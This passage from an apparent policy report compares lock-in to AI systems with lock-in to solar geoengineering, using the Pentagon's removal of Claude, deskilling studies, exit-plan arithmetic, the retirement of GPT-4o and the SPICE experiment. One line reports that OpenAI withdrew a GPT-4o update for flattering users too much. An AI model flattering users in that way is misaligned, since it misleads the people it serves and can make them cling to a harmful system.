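Parker and Irvine concede that a resilient system may never be built, even if building one would be easy. That is a serious objection to any exit plan. A 50-year phase-out would span about a dozen four-year governments, and each could put off its share with little consequence for itself, because the cooling would continue in the meantime. Carbon removal is even easier to put off. A government could announce a removal programme and start the flights but never build the removal plants, and for decades the temperature would be the same as if it had built them.

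McKinnon's doubts about whether governments would restart the flights apply more strongly here, because carbon removal on this scale would be expensive and would not be urgent while the flights continued.

Making deployment conditional on steps already taken, such as spare aircraft that have flown or money in a fund that the operator cannot touch, might help where a more detailed plan would not. Supporters of deployment could object that no programme would pass a test costing trillions of dollars a year, and that people would then suffer heat that cheap flights could have prevented. A compromise would allow each increase in cooling only after a matching amount of carbon removal. This would keep the programme small for a long time, which is an advantage to anyone worried about termination but a serious drawback to anyone who thinks the cooling is needed soon.

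The same condition is much cheaper to meet for AI. A hospital can require a tested fallback before it lets a system read scans unaided, and this takes some staff time and a second contract. Meeting the condition before deployment is also far cheaper than meeting it after an order to stop, as the Pentagon found.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In late February 2026, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately. He gave the Pentagon six months to stop because the military had built the technology into its platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon had insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

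Anthropic's Claude was then the only AI model family on the Pentagon's classified systems, where it was mainly used to sift intelligence reports. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove it. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that exemptions were open only to mission-critical work with "no viable alternative". Units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, but the memo did not require other units to explain how they would cope with their dependence on Claude.

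Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement on 27 February implied a deadline of 27 August, the March memo implied 2 September, and a second memo, dated 2 April, moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) also reports that the Air Force issued its own version of the order on 21 May and that the Air Force Research Laboratory sent a notice to its contractors on 9 July. By then, 98 of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the order from this notice had 23 days to report where they used Anthropic's products and another month to remove them.

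The reporting itself was hard because software firms buy from one another, so a contractor may not know that an application it uses calls Claude. An organisation can list these dependencies at any time, and the work is much easier when nobody is waiting for the list.

People have a good reason to delay a phase-out they expect to be reversed. Many users did not want to stop using Claude. Staff and contractors told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that it was better than the alternatives, and some delayed replacing it because they were still building automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others wanted to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Going slowly was reasonable, since Breaking Defense had noted in July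 that a court could force agencies to undo much of the work. It looked like a worse bet after a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports remarks made on 10 September by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He said that about 90% of the workloads had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that the work on Maven, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, had moved "months ago". In October the Pentagon stated that it had stopped using Claude, although only days earlier sources had said that Claude was still in Maven.

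The dispute over Maven may partly be about definitions, since a platform can run mostly on new models while a few old workflows still call the previous one. Michael did not say what the 90% was a percentage of. He also had an interest in reporting success, and users who liked Claude had an interest in reporting trouble. But by the Pentagon's own account, the job was unfinished two weeks after the original six-month limit, even though the Pentagon had a huge budget, the power to give orders and several rival suppliers eager for the work.

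### Swapping the model and changing the work

Estimates of how long the removal would take ranged from minutes to a year and a half, largely because people were timing different jobs.

Replacing the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that the swap was simple. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks.

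Approval takes longer. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving the tools used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If 90% really had moved by September, either the certifiers worked much faster than Saunders expected or many of the changes did not need the full process.

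Withdrawing a model also affects what people have built around it. Maven contained prompts and workflows written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had made for searching large amounts of data. In the meantime, some staff went back to querying data by hand in Excel.

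Users also have to learn new habits. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about the early stages of a switch. Users may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The weeks after a successful swap could therefore be more dangerous than the weeks before it, so an exit plan should probably schedule extra checking during that period.

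A finished migration can also leave people with less than they had hoped for. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for everyday AI use, only on 31 August. In September one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. That is one person's impression, and the missing features may matter more than the choice of model, but a count of systems moved would not have shown this gap in productivity.

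Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model. Having several suppliers solves the problem the Pentagon faced in 2026, when one company became unacceptable and others could step in. But if a problem affected all the models at once, such as a shared security flaw or a court ban on a whole type of use, having several suppliers would not help and people would have to do the work.

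The military may no longer be able to return target analysis to people at anything like the present volume. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. When an organisation takes on more work because AI can handle it, retraining the old staff restores only the old volume, so its exit plan also has to include which work it would drop.

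### Do people lose the skill?

A human fallback needs people who can still do the job. The best-known evidence that AI use erodes this ability comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study. Four centres introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They included only procedures performed without the software.

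Before the introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), about 39 fewer patients than at the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so other explanations are possible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Two other measures, adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Advanced growths are rare enough that a study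 of this size could easily miss a decline, but the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per procedure is harder to reconcile with doctors having become worse at looking.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that a later prospective trial found no improvement or decline in doctors' unaided skill. This is probably the Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Together, the colonoscopy studies justify testing doctors' unaided performance, but not assuming that it falls by a fifth in three months.

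Controlled experiments give clearer results on simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on 12 problems with an AI's help and then lost access to it. They solved more problems than a control group while they had the help, but afterward they solved 57% on average, fewer than the control group, and gave up more often. The screening in this first experiment removed people who could not do basic fractions, but it could not exclude those who passed by using the AI's answers. The researchers designed a second experiment to address this weakness.

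*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. In a final round without AI, those who had earlier asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may only reflect weaker solvers asking more often. More important for a manager, people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did alone. An office therefore cannot use its everyday output with AI to judge how well its staff would work without it.

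How people use the AI also seems to matter. In a study by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on later exams taken without it than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the gap.

These experiments mostly show people failing to learn, or losing the will to persist, within a short time. Experienced claims officers who stop practising for eight years are in a different position, and hardly anyone has studied them. AI researchers have done little to fill the gap. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling.

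### A simulation of practice without AI

With so little long-term data, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model instead. It represents human capability H on a scale from 0 to 1 and the share of work delegated to AI as D. Capability changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part describes learning. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, 1 − D, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The second part describes forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. α sets the speed of learning, β sets the speed of forgetting, and ε, set at 0.01, gives people with no skill left a small ability to relearn. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their colleagues delegate too.

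The "paradox" is that a better AI can leave people and AI together more fragile. In the simulations, human capability stays above 0.8 while the AI's own capability is below 0.8, and then drops steeply at around 0.85. With the AI at 0.9 and always available, human capability settles at 0.127. The simulated people do better when the AI is sometimes unavailable, because they then have to practise:

| Share of time without AI | Capability at which people settle |
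|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.160 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.346 |

These results come from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps. The model's forgetting rate for medicine comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, so any doubts about that study apply to the rate too. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but with internet use as a proxy for AI, and many other things could explain why those scores fell. They call the sharp threshold a hypothesis.

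Even taken at face value, the 2.7-fold improvement raises capability only to 0.346, well below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues treat as the threshold for resilience. In separate runs on compulsory practice, people passed 0.5 only when they did 40% of their tasks without AI, which few employers would accept for a skill they hope never to need.

The equation gives a plausible reason not to delay retraining, which may be quick while some experienced people remain and very slow once they have gone. In the equation, with no delegation, someone with half the full skill relearns about 25 times as fast as someone with none. The exact ratio depends on ε, which is a guess for most jobs, but the pattern is familiar to people who have tried to revive a language they once half knew.

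### The office's fourteen months

Return to the invented benefits office, whose staff can now handle 300 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day. To do without AI they must regain capacity for 700 more. Suppose that hiring and practice add capacity for 50 claims a day each month. A full phase-out then takes

700 / 50 = 14 months

Each month the office moves another 50 daily claims from the AI to its staff, so no backlog builds up. If the supplier gives only six months' notice, staff can handle only 600 claims a day when the AI stops, and the backlog passes the tolerable limit of 2,100 in about five days. It reaches around 50,000 claims over the next eight months, while retraining continues. To avoid this, the office would need a contract with 14 months' notice.

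It could manage with less retraining if a second AI supplier were ready to take over, because the staff would only have to handle the work until the second system started. If the second system takes N days to start, the staff need a daily capacity of at least 1,000 − 2,100/N.

| Time for a second supplier to start | Daily capacity staff need | Retraining needed from 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 300 | none |
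| 5 days | 580 | about 6 months |
| 10 days | 790 | about 10 months |
| 30 days | 930 | about 13 months |
| 1 year | 994 | about 14 months |

Keeping a spare system approved and connected is far more useful than knowing that other companies sell one. A second supplier that can start in three days removes the need for the whole retraining programme, at least for failures that affect only the first supplier, while one that still needs a year of certification removes almost none of that need.

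The estimate of 50 claims a month is the least reliable number here. The simulation suggests that progress may be slow at first if the experienced staff have left, because nobody is there to teach the recruits. An office that waits until its capacity has fallen to 100 would need 18 months at a steady 50 a month, and probably longer.

### Writing and rehearsing the plan

An exit plan for an AI deployment would need at least the following. The list is inferred from the geoengineering proposals and the Pentagon's experience, not taken from a published standard.

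- An inventory of every function that uses the system, including uses hidden inside products from other suppliers.
- For each function, the buffer period, and the work that the organisation would drop first if it had to.
- A named fallback, with the date on which somebody last tested it and how long it took to start.
- The phase-out rate that staff can sustain, and a contract whose notice period is at least as long as the phase-out.
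- A cap on the AI's share of the work until the fallback has passed its test.
- Money for retraining and for a second supplier, set aside at the start so that a later manager cannot quietly cut it.
- The name of whoever can order an exit, the grounds for an exemption and the date on which each exemption expires.

With an open-weight model, each organisation that runs a copy has to write its own plan.

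An organisation finds out whether its exit plan works by rehearsing it. Park and colleagues suggest "fire drills" for AI failures and mention military training with degraded equipment as a model. They also cite American aviation guidance that recommends more manual flying during quiet phases of a flight. That timing is sensible because pilots practise when a mistake is easiest to correct.

The benefits office should start with a small drill. Switching off the AI for a whole day would leave 700 claims unprocessed, a third of the backlog the office can tolerate. A half-day drill would leave 350, which the office could clear in three and a half days if, with the AI back on, it can process 100 more claims a day than arrive. An even safer first step is to have one team work without AI for a morning, on claims that include some with known answers, so that managers can measure errors as well as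 speed. Managers should pick the team at random, since volunteers will probably be the people who have kept in practice at working without AI.

Later drills can test other parts of the plan. One might switch the office to its second supplier for a day, with extra checks for the new system's mistakes. Another might be held without warning, or while the most experienced officer is on leave.

Drills measure a skill but do little to maintain it. A half-day drill every three months takes up less than 1% of working time, and in the simulation even spending 5% of working time without AI raised capability only from 0.127 to 0.160. To maintain the skill, staff need regular unaided work. The office could rotate them so that each person spends one day a week processing claims by hand while the AI handles the rest. This reduces output every week, which makes the rotation tempting to cut when budgets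 are tight.

The office should revise its plan using the results of each drill. If staff can manage only 250 claims a day instead of the planned 300, the phase-out takes 15 months, and the office has to ask its supplier for another month's notice.

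## Checking whether a deployment will become locked in

An office can rehearse an exit plan every year and still never use it, because the people with the power to order the exit may by then have strong reasons to keep a harmful system. McKinnon's *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* offers a definition that helps to spot this. A society is locked in to a technology when it keeps the technology because leaving would be so expensive or disruptive, rather than because the technology is good. This differs from dependence, since a hospital depends on electricity but would still choose it on its merits.

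Critics of geoengineering make three claims about lock-in that are easily confused but need separate evidence: that research will lead to deployment, that nobody will be able to end a deployment, and that the mere prospect of cooling will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Researchers call this last effect mitigation deterrence, or moral hazard. It could occur even without deployment, for example if a government cut emissions too slowly because it expected the cooling, then abandoned the technology after ten years of research.

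### Does research slide into deployment?

Jamieson's *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996) argued that research often "leads unreflectively to development" for two reasons. Many people assume that whatever can be done should be done, and they dismiss objectors as Luddites. A research programme also creates a community of experts with an interest in the technology, and decision-makers then rely on those experts for advice. Jamieson had studied this pattern in medicine, where society often examined the ethical questions only after it had committed itself. He still reluctantly wanted the research to continue, because cooling might one day be the lesser evil, provided that ethical review shaped the programme from the start.

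McKinnon adds four feedbacks, adapted from general work on how technologies become entrenched. Once a programme has paid its start-up costs, continuing it is cheaper than launching an alternative. The programme also improves with experience, so untried alternatives look steadily worse. People get used to it, and children who grow up under a paler sky may not miss the old one. Finally, each country's programme gives other countries a reason to speed up their own. McKinnon also argues that the last field test of aerosol cooling would be deployment itself, because smaller releases can't show the effects of a global one.

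Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, divides the slippery-slope argument against geoengineering research into two premises, that research will lead to deployment and that there are decisive moral reasons against deploying. He doubts both. Against the first, he notes that only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development, and that South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled it. On the second, he accepts that the reasons against deploying today are decisive. But he thinks nobody can yet say whether they would outweigh the reasons in favour in a hotter world, and that more research may be the only way to find out.

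The drug figure is weaker support than it seems because some compounds fail when a regulator judges them unsafe, and Callies notes that no regulator oversaw geoengineering research. South Africa shows that a government can give up a finished technology, but it is a single case.

In *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, Andow (2023) reads the critics as fearing that whoever decides on deployment will pay too little attention to whether anyone has answered the moral objections. If a catastrophe is a credible possibility, that fear justifies precautions even when deployment is far from certain, so in his view the critics never needed to show that deployment was inevitable. This version of the argument is also easier to check, because an approver can ask which finding would stop the project and who has both the power and the motive to act on it.

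For *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?*, Bellamy and Healey asked sixteen people from government, industry, campaign groups and universities to write storylines for the next twenty years of research at a one-day workshop in London. The participants had trouble imagining how a slide from research to deployment would start, and they foresaw so many obstacles that Bellamy and Healey recommended incentives for research rather than constraints on it. The expectations of sixteen people are weak evidence, and the workshop took place before investors put serious money into companies such as Stardust. In *An earth system governance perspective on solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Horton (2020) suggest that the obstacles might be real because no domestic constituency actively supported the technology, so politicians had little to gain from backing it and something to lose.

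Carbon removal went from taboo to policy. *From Taboo to Assumed* (Hassan and Peterson, 2026), an essay in DSG's series on other technologies, describes how this happened. Climate modellers built large amounts of removal into their pathways for limiting warming to 1.5°C before political bodies formally took up the subject, and no government had debated that choice. *Geoengineering* (Cairns, 2014) reviews research on a related process, "cognitive lock-in", in which the framing of an assessment favours some options before anyone compares them.

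Hassan and Peterson also describe a slide that stopped. In 2012 an entrepreneur dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific to make plankton bloom and absorb carbon. The backlash was swift, and governments moved to restrict ocean fertilisation to legitimate research. One difference between the two cases is that climate targets had come to rely on carbon removal in general, but nobody's plans relied on ocean fertilisation.

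### Could anyone end a deployment?

Burns wrote in *Climate Geoengineering* (2011) that deployment could be "the quintessential act of generational selfishness", because later generations would have to "stick with the program" or face catastrophe. Parker and Irvine cite Burns and a 2012 paper by Ott for the idea that fear of termination shock could keep the cooling going even after people discovered it was doing damage.

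Cairns separates this technical lock-in, in which stopping causes a harmful physical rebound, from social lock-in. Expensive infrastructure has owners and investors who want to keep it running, whether or not stopping would hurt anyone else. Her example is a network of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Stopping them would cause no rebound, but many people would lose money.

Parker and Irvine call the common claim that solar geoengineering cannot be stopped once started "just not accurate". They are right about the physics, but that answers only the technical half of the problem. A phase-out at their rate of fifty years per degree would give the owners of the fleet decades to argue for pausing it.

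The political theorist John Dryzek, whom Reynolds and Horton quote, expects the institutions in charge of solar geoengineering to cause lock-in too. He argues that they would have to be "global, paramount and permanent" and would close off other options. A programme that covers only a temporary overshoot would not need permanent institutions, but even that programme could last longer than most existing international bodies have.

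### What many operators prevent

Parker and Irvine find that no country could end the cooling alone, which they call "a double-edged sword". Having spare operators prevents a termination shock, but it also means that people harmed by the cooling can stop it only by persuading every government able to continue it.

An invented example shows how the two effects grow together. Suppose each operator could maintain the cooling alone, has a 10% chance of breaking down in a given year, and has a 50% chance of agreeing to stop if a harmed region asks. If the operators break down and decide independently, the chances are as follows.

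| Number of operators | Chance that all break down | Chance that all agree to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 3% |

Real operators would not be independent. One war could ground several fleets, and a powerful state that wanted to stop would put pressure on the rest to stop too. Both outcomes are therefore more likely than the table shows, but each extra operator still makes them less likely.

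Parker and Irvine say that the people harmed by solar geoengineering might be a minority or conceivably a majority, and that the problem would be worst for those who are poor and lack a strong political voice. Asking for a gradual exit would not solve it, because any capable state could replace the particles that others had stopped releasing. McKinnon expects a worse outcome. She argues that the easiest way to arrange dispersed fleets, spares and defences is for a few powerful states and companies to band together, so only those that had chosen the cooling could end it.

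Parker and Irvine suggest agreeing on the deployment as widely as possible beforehand and supporting compensation and adaptation. That would help, but a harmed country would still depend on the operators' goodwill decades later. A stronger arrangement, inferred from their finding, would separate running the programme from deciding whether it continues. Several states would keep the aircraft flying, and harmed regions would have the right to trigger a phase-out. That right would be difficult to define. Jamieson asks whether a mandate for deployment would need unanimity, a simple majority or a decision of the UN Security Council, and the same question applies to ending deployment. If any one government could end the cooling, each could threaten to do so in unrelated disputes. Requiring an independent finding of serious harm first would reduce that danger.

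Open-weight AI models are an extreme case of lock-in that both benefits and harms people. Users cannot lose access to the model because no one can withdraw it, even for a person whose face it has been used to put into fake pornography.

Hosted models have a milder version of the problem. If every supplier's system misses skin cancer more often on dark skin, switching suppliers doesn't help the patients who are harmed, and each supplier can say that its rivals are no better. However, a national regulator can impose the same rule on every supplier in its market, whereas a country harmed by aerosol cooling has no comparable authority over states to turn to.

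### Does the prospect of cooling weaken emissions cuts?

Conversable Economist's *Is Geoengineering Research Objectionable?* (2021) states the worry that people who expect a cheap technical fix in a few years will be less willing to support emissions cuts now. Reynolds and Horton describe three ways this could happen. Governments might rely on cooling instead of cutting emissions, the public might become complacent, and the research might take up a growing share of limited resources.

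Experiments have mostly tested whether learning about solar geoengineering makes the public complacent about warming, and most have not found that it does. In a German experiment with more than 650 people, published in 2016, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz told some participants about stratospheric aerosol injection and gave everyone the chance to buy carbon offsets. Those told about it bought more offsets, apparently because they found the idea threatening. Studies in Britain, Sweden and the United States have also found that learning about solar geoengineering can increase concern about warming.

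How geoengineering is described matters, though. In an American experiment that Raimi and colleagues published in 2019, people who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emissions cuts less. Describing it as a partial solution had a smaller effect.

All these studies measure how people react to a description of something unfamiliar and rather alarming. A programme that had run quietly for twenty years might have the opposite effect. Also, members of the public do not set energy policy or decide which technologies to finance.

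ECGI's *Cooling the Planet on Credit* describes an economic model in which deterrence can occur without complacency. Innovators work on clean energy and carbon removal partly because they expect a high future price for avoiding carbon damage. Cooling lowers that price and therefore their reward. In the model's baseline, the prospect of deployment alone delays large-scale carbon removal, the technology that would let the world stop the cooling. Fear of termination eventually revives the research, but only after substantial masked damage has built up.

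This mechanism follows from ordinary economics, since people invest less when they expect a lower return. Surveys of public attitudes cannot test it, because it would operate even if everyone were more worried than before. The experiments therefore give some reassurance about voters but hardly any about investors. The size and timing of the effect depend on the model's assumptions.

### Two arguments that AI lock-in has begun

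In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that AI lock-in is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations. They define lock-in as a process in which excessive reliance on AI erodes people's skills and their ability to function independently, leaving everyone exposed when the systems become unavailable or compromised. Service disruptions and geopolitical conflicts could make the damage worse. They want AI safety researchers to treat lock-in as a risk alongside misaligned systems and lost jobs, and to prepare for it before the dependence becomes irreversible.

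One objection is that they rely on detailed scenarios, which can show how lock-in might spread from one person's lost skill to a national failure, but not how far it has spread. The studies of skill loss discussed in the previous section have mixed results and are mostly short.

Another objection is that Kim and colleagues describe something closer to what this report calls dependence. People who can no longer navigate without a satellite map have lost a skill, but most would choose the map again. Under McKinnon's definition, they are locked in only if a better option exists and the difficulty of switching keeps them from it. The distinction affects the remedy, because people who are dependent need a fallback and people who are locked in need an easier way to switch.

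*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI gradually takes over those roles, these institutions will have less reason to respond to people, who could end up with little influence over their future even if no AI system rebels. Competition puts any company or country that holds back at a disadvantage, and the changes reinforce one another. For instance, a state that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to workers.

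*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes this kind of pathway seriously but notes that delegation alone does not permanently disempower anyone. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An argument for permanent disempowerment has to explain how each of these safeguards would fail.

Another objection is that pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies, although few employers need their work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those democracies still depend on the work of other people, who can strike or refuse an order. Nobody has seen how well voting rights survive without such workers, so the disagreement is hard to settle from history. The three safeguards that Sienicki and Sienicki name are more useful to someone approving a single deployment, because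 that person can check whether they exist.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users protested immediately. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

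On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but did not prevent it, so the model was never fully locked in. The 0.1% figure understates users' attachment, because OpenAI had already made a newer model the default and put GPT-4o behind a subscription. Even so, 0.1% of a service's hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people.

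Most of the users who wanted GPT-4o back could do the same tasks with the newer model, so a test of whether their work could continue would have predicted little resistance. Many missed the model's manner. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. A trait that makes a model harmful to some users may also make them fight to keep it, and a company that earns subscription revenue from those users has a reason to give in.

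### Does relying on AI deter training?

Training people, like cutting emissions, costs money now and brings benefits later, some of them to others. An employer who trains a claims officer bears the whole cost and may lose the officer to another employer. AI gives that employer another reason to put off training. The comparison with cutting emissions is an inference and does not appear in any of the geoengineering sources.

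The deterrence could begin before anyone deploys the AI, as it does in the model that ECGI describes, where innovators respond to the expected price of carbon. Students similarly respond to the wages and job prospects they expect. If they think AI will read most X-rays in ten years, fewer will spend those years becoming radiologists.

Radiology is an early test, and the result is mostly reassuring. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported that year in *Works in Progress*. Demand for scans had kept growing, and hospitals still needed doctors to interpret them. However, hospitals planned those places while AI still needed a radiologist beside it. Professions where AI can do the whole job will be a stronger test. The number of trainees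 in those professions is worth watching because it falls years before the number of experts does.

### What keeps each technology in place

For geoengineering, these forces are all still predictions, because there is no fleet to pay off and no population used to the cooling. Commercial AI already has customers, revenue and expensive infrastructure. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a projection that worldwide data-centre demand will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of capacity. Companies that have paid for those data centres will want to keep them busy.

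McKinnon's four feedbacks are all easy to recognise in AI, though applying them to AI is also an inference. Suppliers spread the cost of training a model over millions of customers and can learn from how people use it. Staff who have never worked without AI regard it as normal, and each company adopts it partly because its competitors have.

McKinnon also distinguishes lock-in to one programme from lock-in to a type of technology, and this distinction explains much of the AI record so far. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude, but in both cases people switched to another AI model. A data centre can run whichever model its owner prefers, so the money already spent on it is a reason to keep using AI but does little to keep any single model in use. An approver who asks only whether the supplier could be replaced may be reassured by the answer and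 miss the larger commitment to using AI at all.

Most AI lock-in is social in Cairns's sense, with no physical effect like the warming that would return if solar geoengineering stopped. People can therefore undo it by changing contracts, budgets and training, but they have to do so against the wishes of those who benefit from it.

### Warning signs before approval

McKinnon wants the rules for geoengineering research to include continuous oversight to detect lock-in, and a way to slow or shut down a programme at minimal cost if lock-in appears. She says explicitly that she is not arguing for a moratorium. She doesn't specify which signs overseers should look for, because she considers that an empirical question. The five signs below are inferences from the arguments in this section, chosen because an approver can check each one from documents before an AI system goes live.

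| Warning sign | What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has priced an alternative | Dated quotations for a rival system and for doing the work without AI | Without a price, nobody can tell whether the system stays on merit |
| Staff capacity is falling | Results of unaided tests over time, and the number of trainees | Leaving becomes more expensive every year |
| The contract has no exit terms | A notice period, a limit on exit fees, and the right to take records and workflows away | The supplier can set the price of leaving later |
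| The operator judges its own renewal | An outside reviewer whom the operator does not pay, and a finding that would end the contract | Jamieson's interest group would be advising on its own future |
| Harmed groups have no veto | A list of who could be harmed, and a way for them to force a suspension or phase-out | Parker and Irvine's harmed minority would have no way to end it |

On the fourth sign, Hassan and Peterson describe how voluntary schemes for certifying carbon removal went wrong. Such schemes tend to produce only the appearance of oversight when the project being checked pays the checker and the checker earns more by certifying more.

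The benefits office from the earlier sections shows how the signs combine. Suppose that a rival system would save the office b dollars a year, that switching would cost S dollars once, and that the manager plans T years ahead. The manager keeps the old system if

S > b × T

If switching costs $1 million and saves $200,000 a year, the manager, who has a three-year budget, counts only $600,000 in savings and stays with the old system. Switching would save $2 million over ten years, so the short budget locks the office in to the worse system. Suppose the old system also wrongly refuses claims worth $400,000 a year and the rival would not. The claimants bear that loss, so the manager doesn't count it. A reviewer who did would compare $1 million with $1.8 million over the same three years and recommend switching.

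An exit clause that cut the switching cost to $500,000 would change the manager's own answer, with no need for an outside reviewer. Exit terms are therefore the easiest of the five to fix, as long as the office negotiates them before it signs. A veto for claimants is harder to design. If any one claimant could halt the system, someone would do so in the first week, but a tribunal could order a phase-out once wrongful refusals passed an agreed rate.

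A warning sign need not always block approval. McKinnon accepts that some lock-in is probably inevitable when societies scale up a technology, and that some kinds are much less dangerous than others. In *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, Tang (2023) considers short-term lock-ins preferable to unchecked feedback loops. A two-year contract with a high exit fee locks the office in, but everyone knows when it ends. A decline in staff capacity can continue indefinitely, and neither the supplier nor the manager has much reason to report it.

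People who could be harmed by copies of an open-weight model would need to be able to veto the model before its weights are published, because afterwards the publisher has no contract that it could amend or refuse to renew.

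## Testing in stages under outside review

Some of these warning signs appear only after people start using a technology, which is a good reason to test it on a small scale first. Geoengineering researchers have been trying to do this for about fifteen years. Three of the four best-known attempts ended early, and the fourth, a British government programme, started its first outdoor test in January 2026. None of the tests was large enough to affect the climate. People objected because nobody had consulted them, or because they distrusted the purpose of the test, the patents behind it or the bigger tests that might follow.

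### SPICE: a bathful of water and a patent

The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project (SPICE) began in 2010 with money from Britain's public research councils. For its one outdoor test, engineers planned to hang a one-kilometre hose from a balloon and pump about 150 litres of water up it, roughly a bathful (Cressey, 2012, *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*). The University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival* says they wanted to learn how the balloon and hose would behave over time in different weather.

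The research councils put the funding for this test behind a stage gate, a checkpoint that a project must pass to get money for its next stage. Jinnah and Dove describe five criteria for passing it. Two covered safety, risk management and compliance with regulations. The other three required the team to communicate clearly with the public, to think through the technology's future uses and impacts, and to engage with the public and other interested groups. A panel of natural and social scientists, plus one member from a non-governmental organisation, advised on whether the team had met the criteria, and the councils made the decision.

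The project leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in 2012. SRM360's *SPICE* gives his two reasons. Governments had not agreed on any rules for such research, and two team members had applied for a patent related to the hose before the project started. Their colleagues learned of the application about a year into the project and worried that someone would use the patent for commercial gain. Campaigners had also attacked the experiment, and people still debate how much each pressure mattered.

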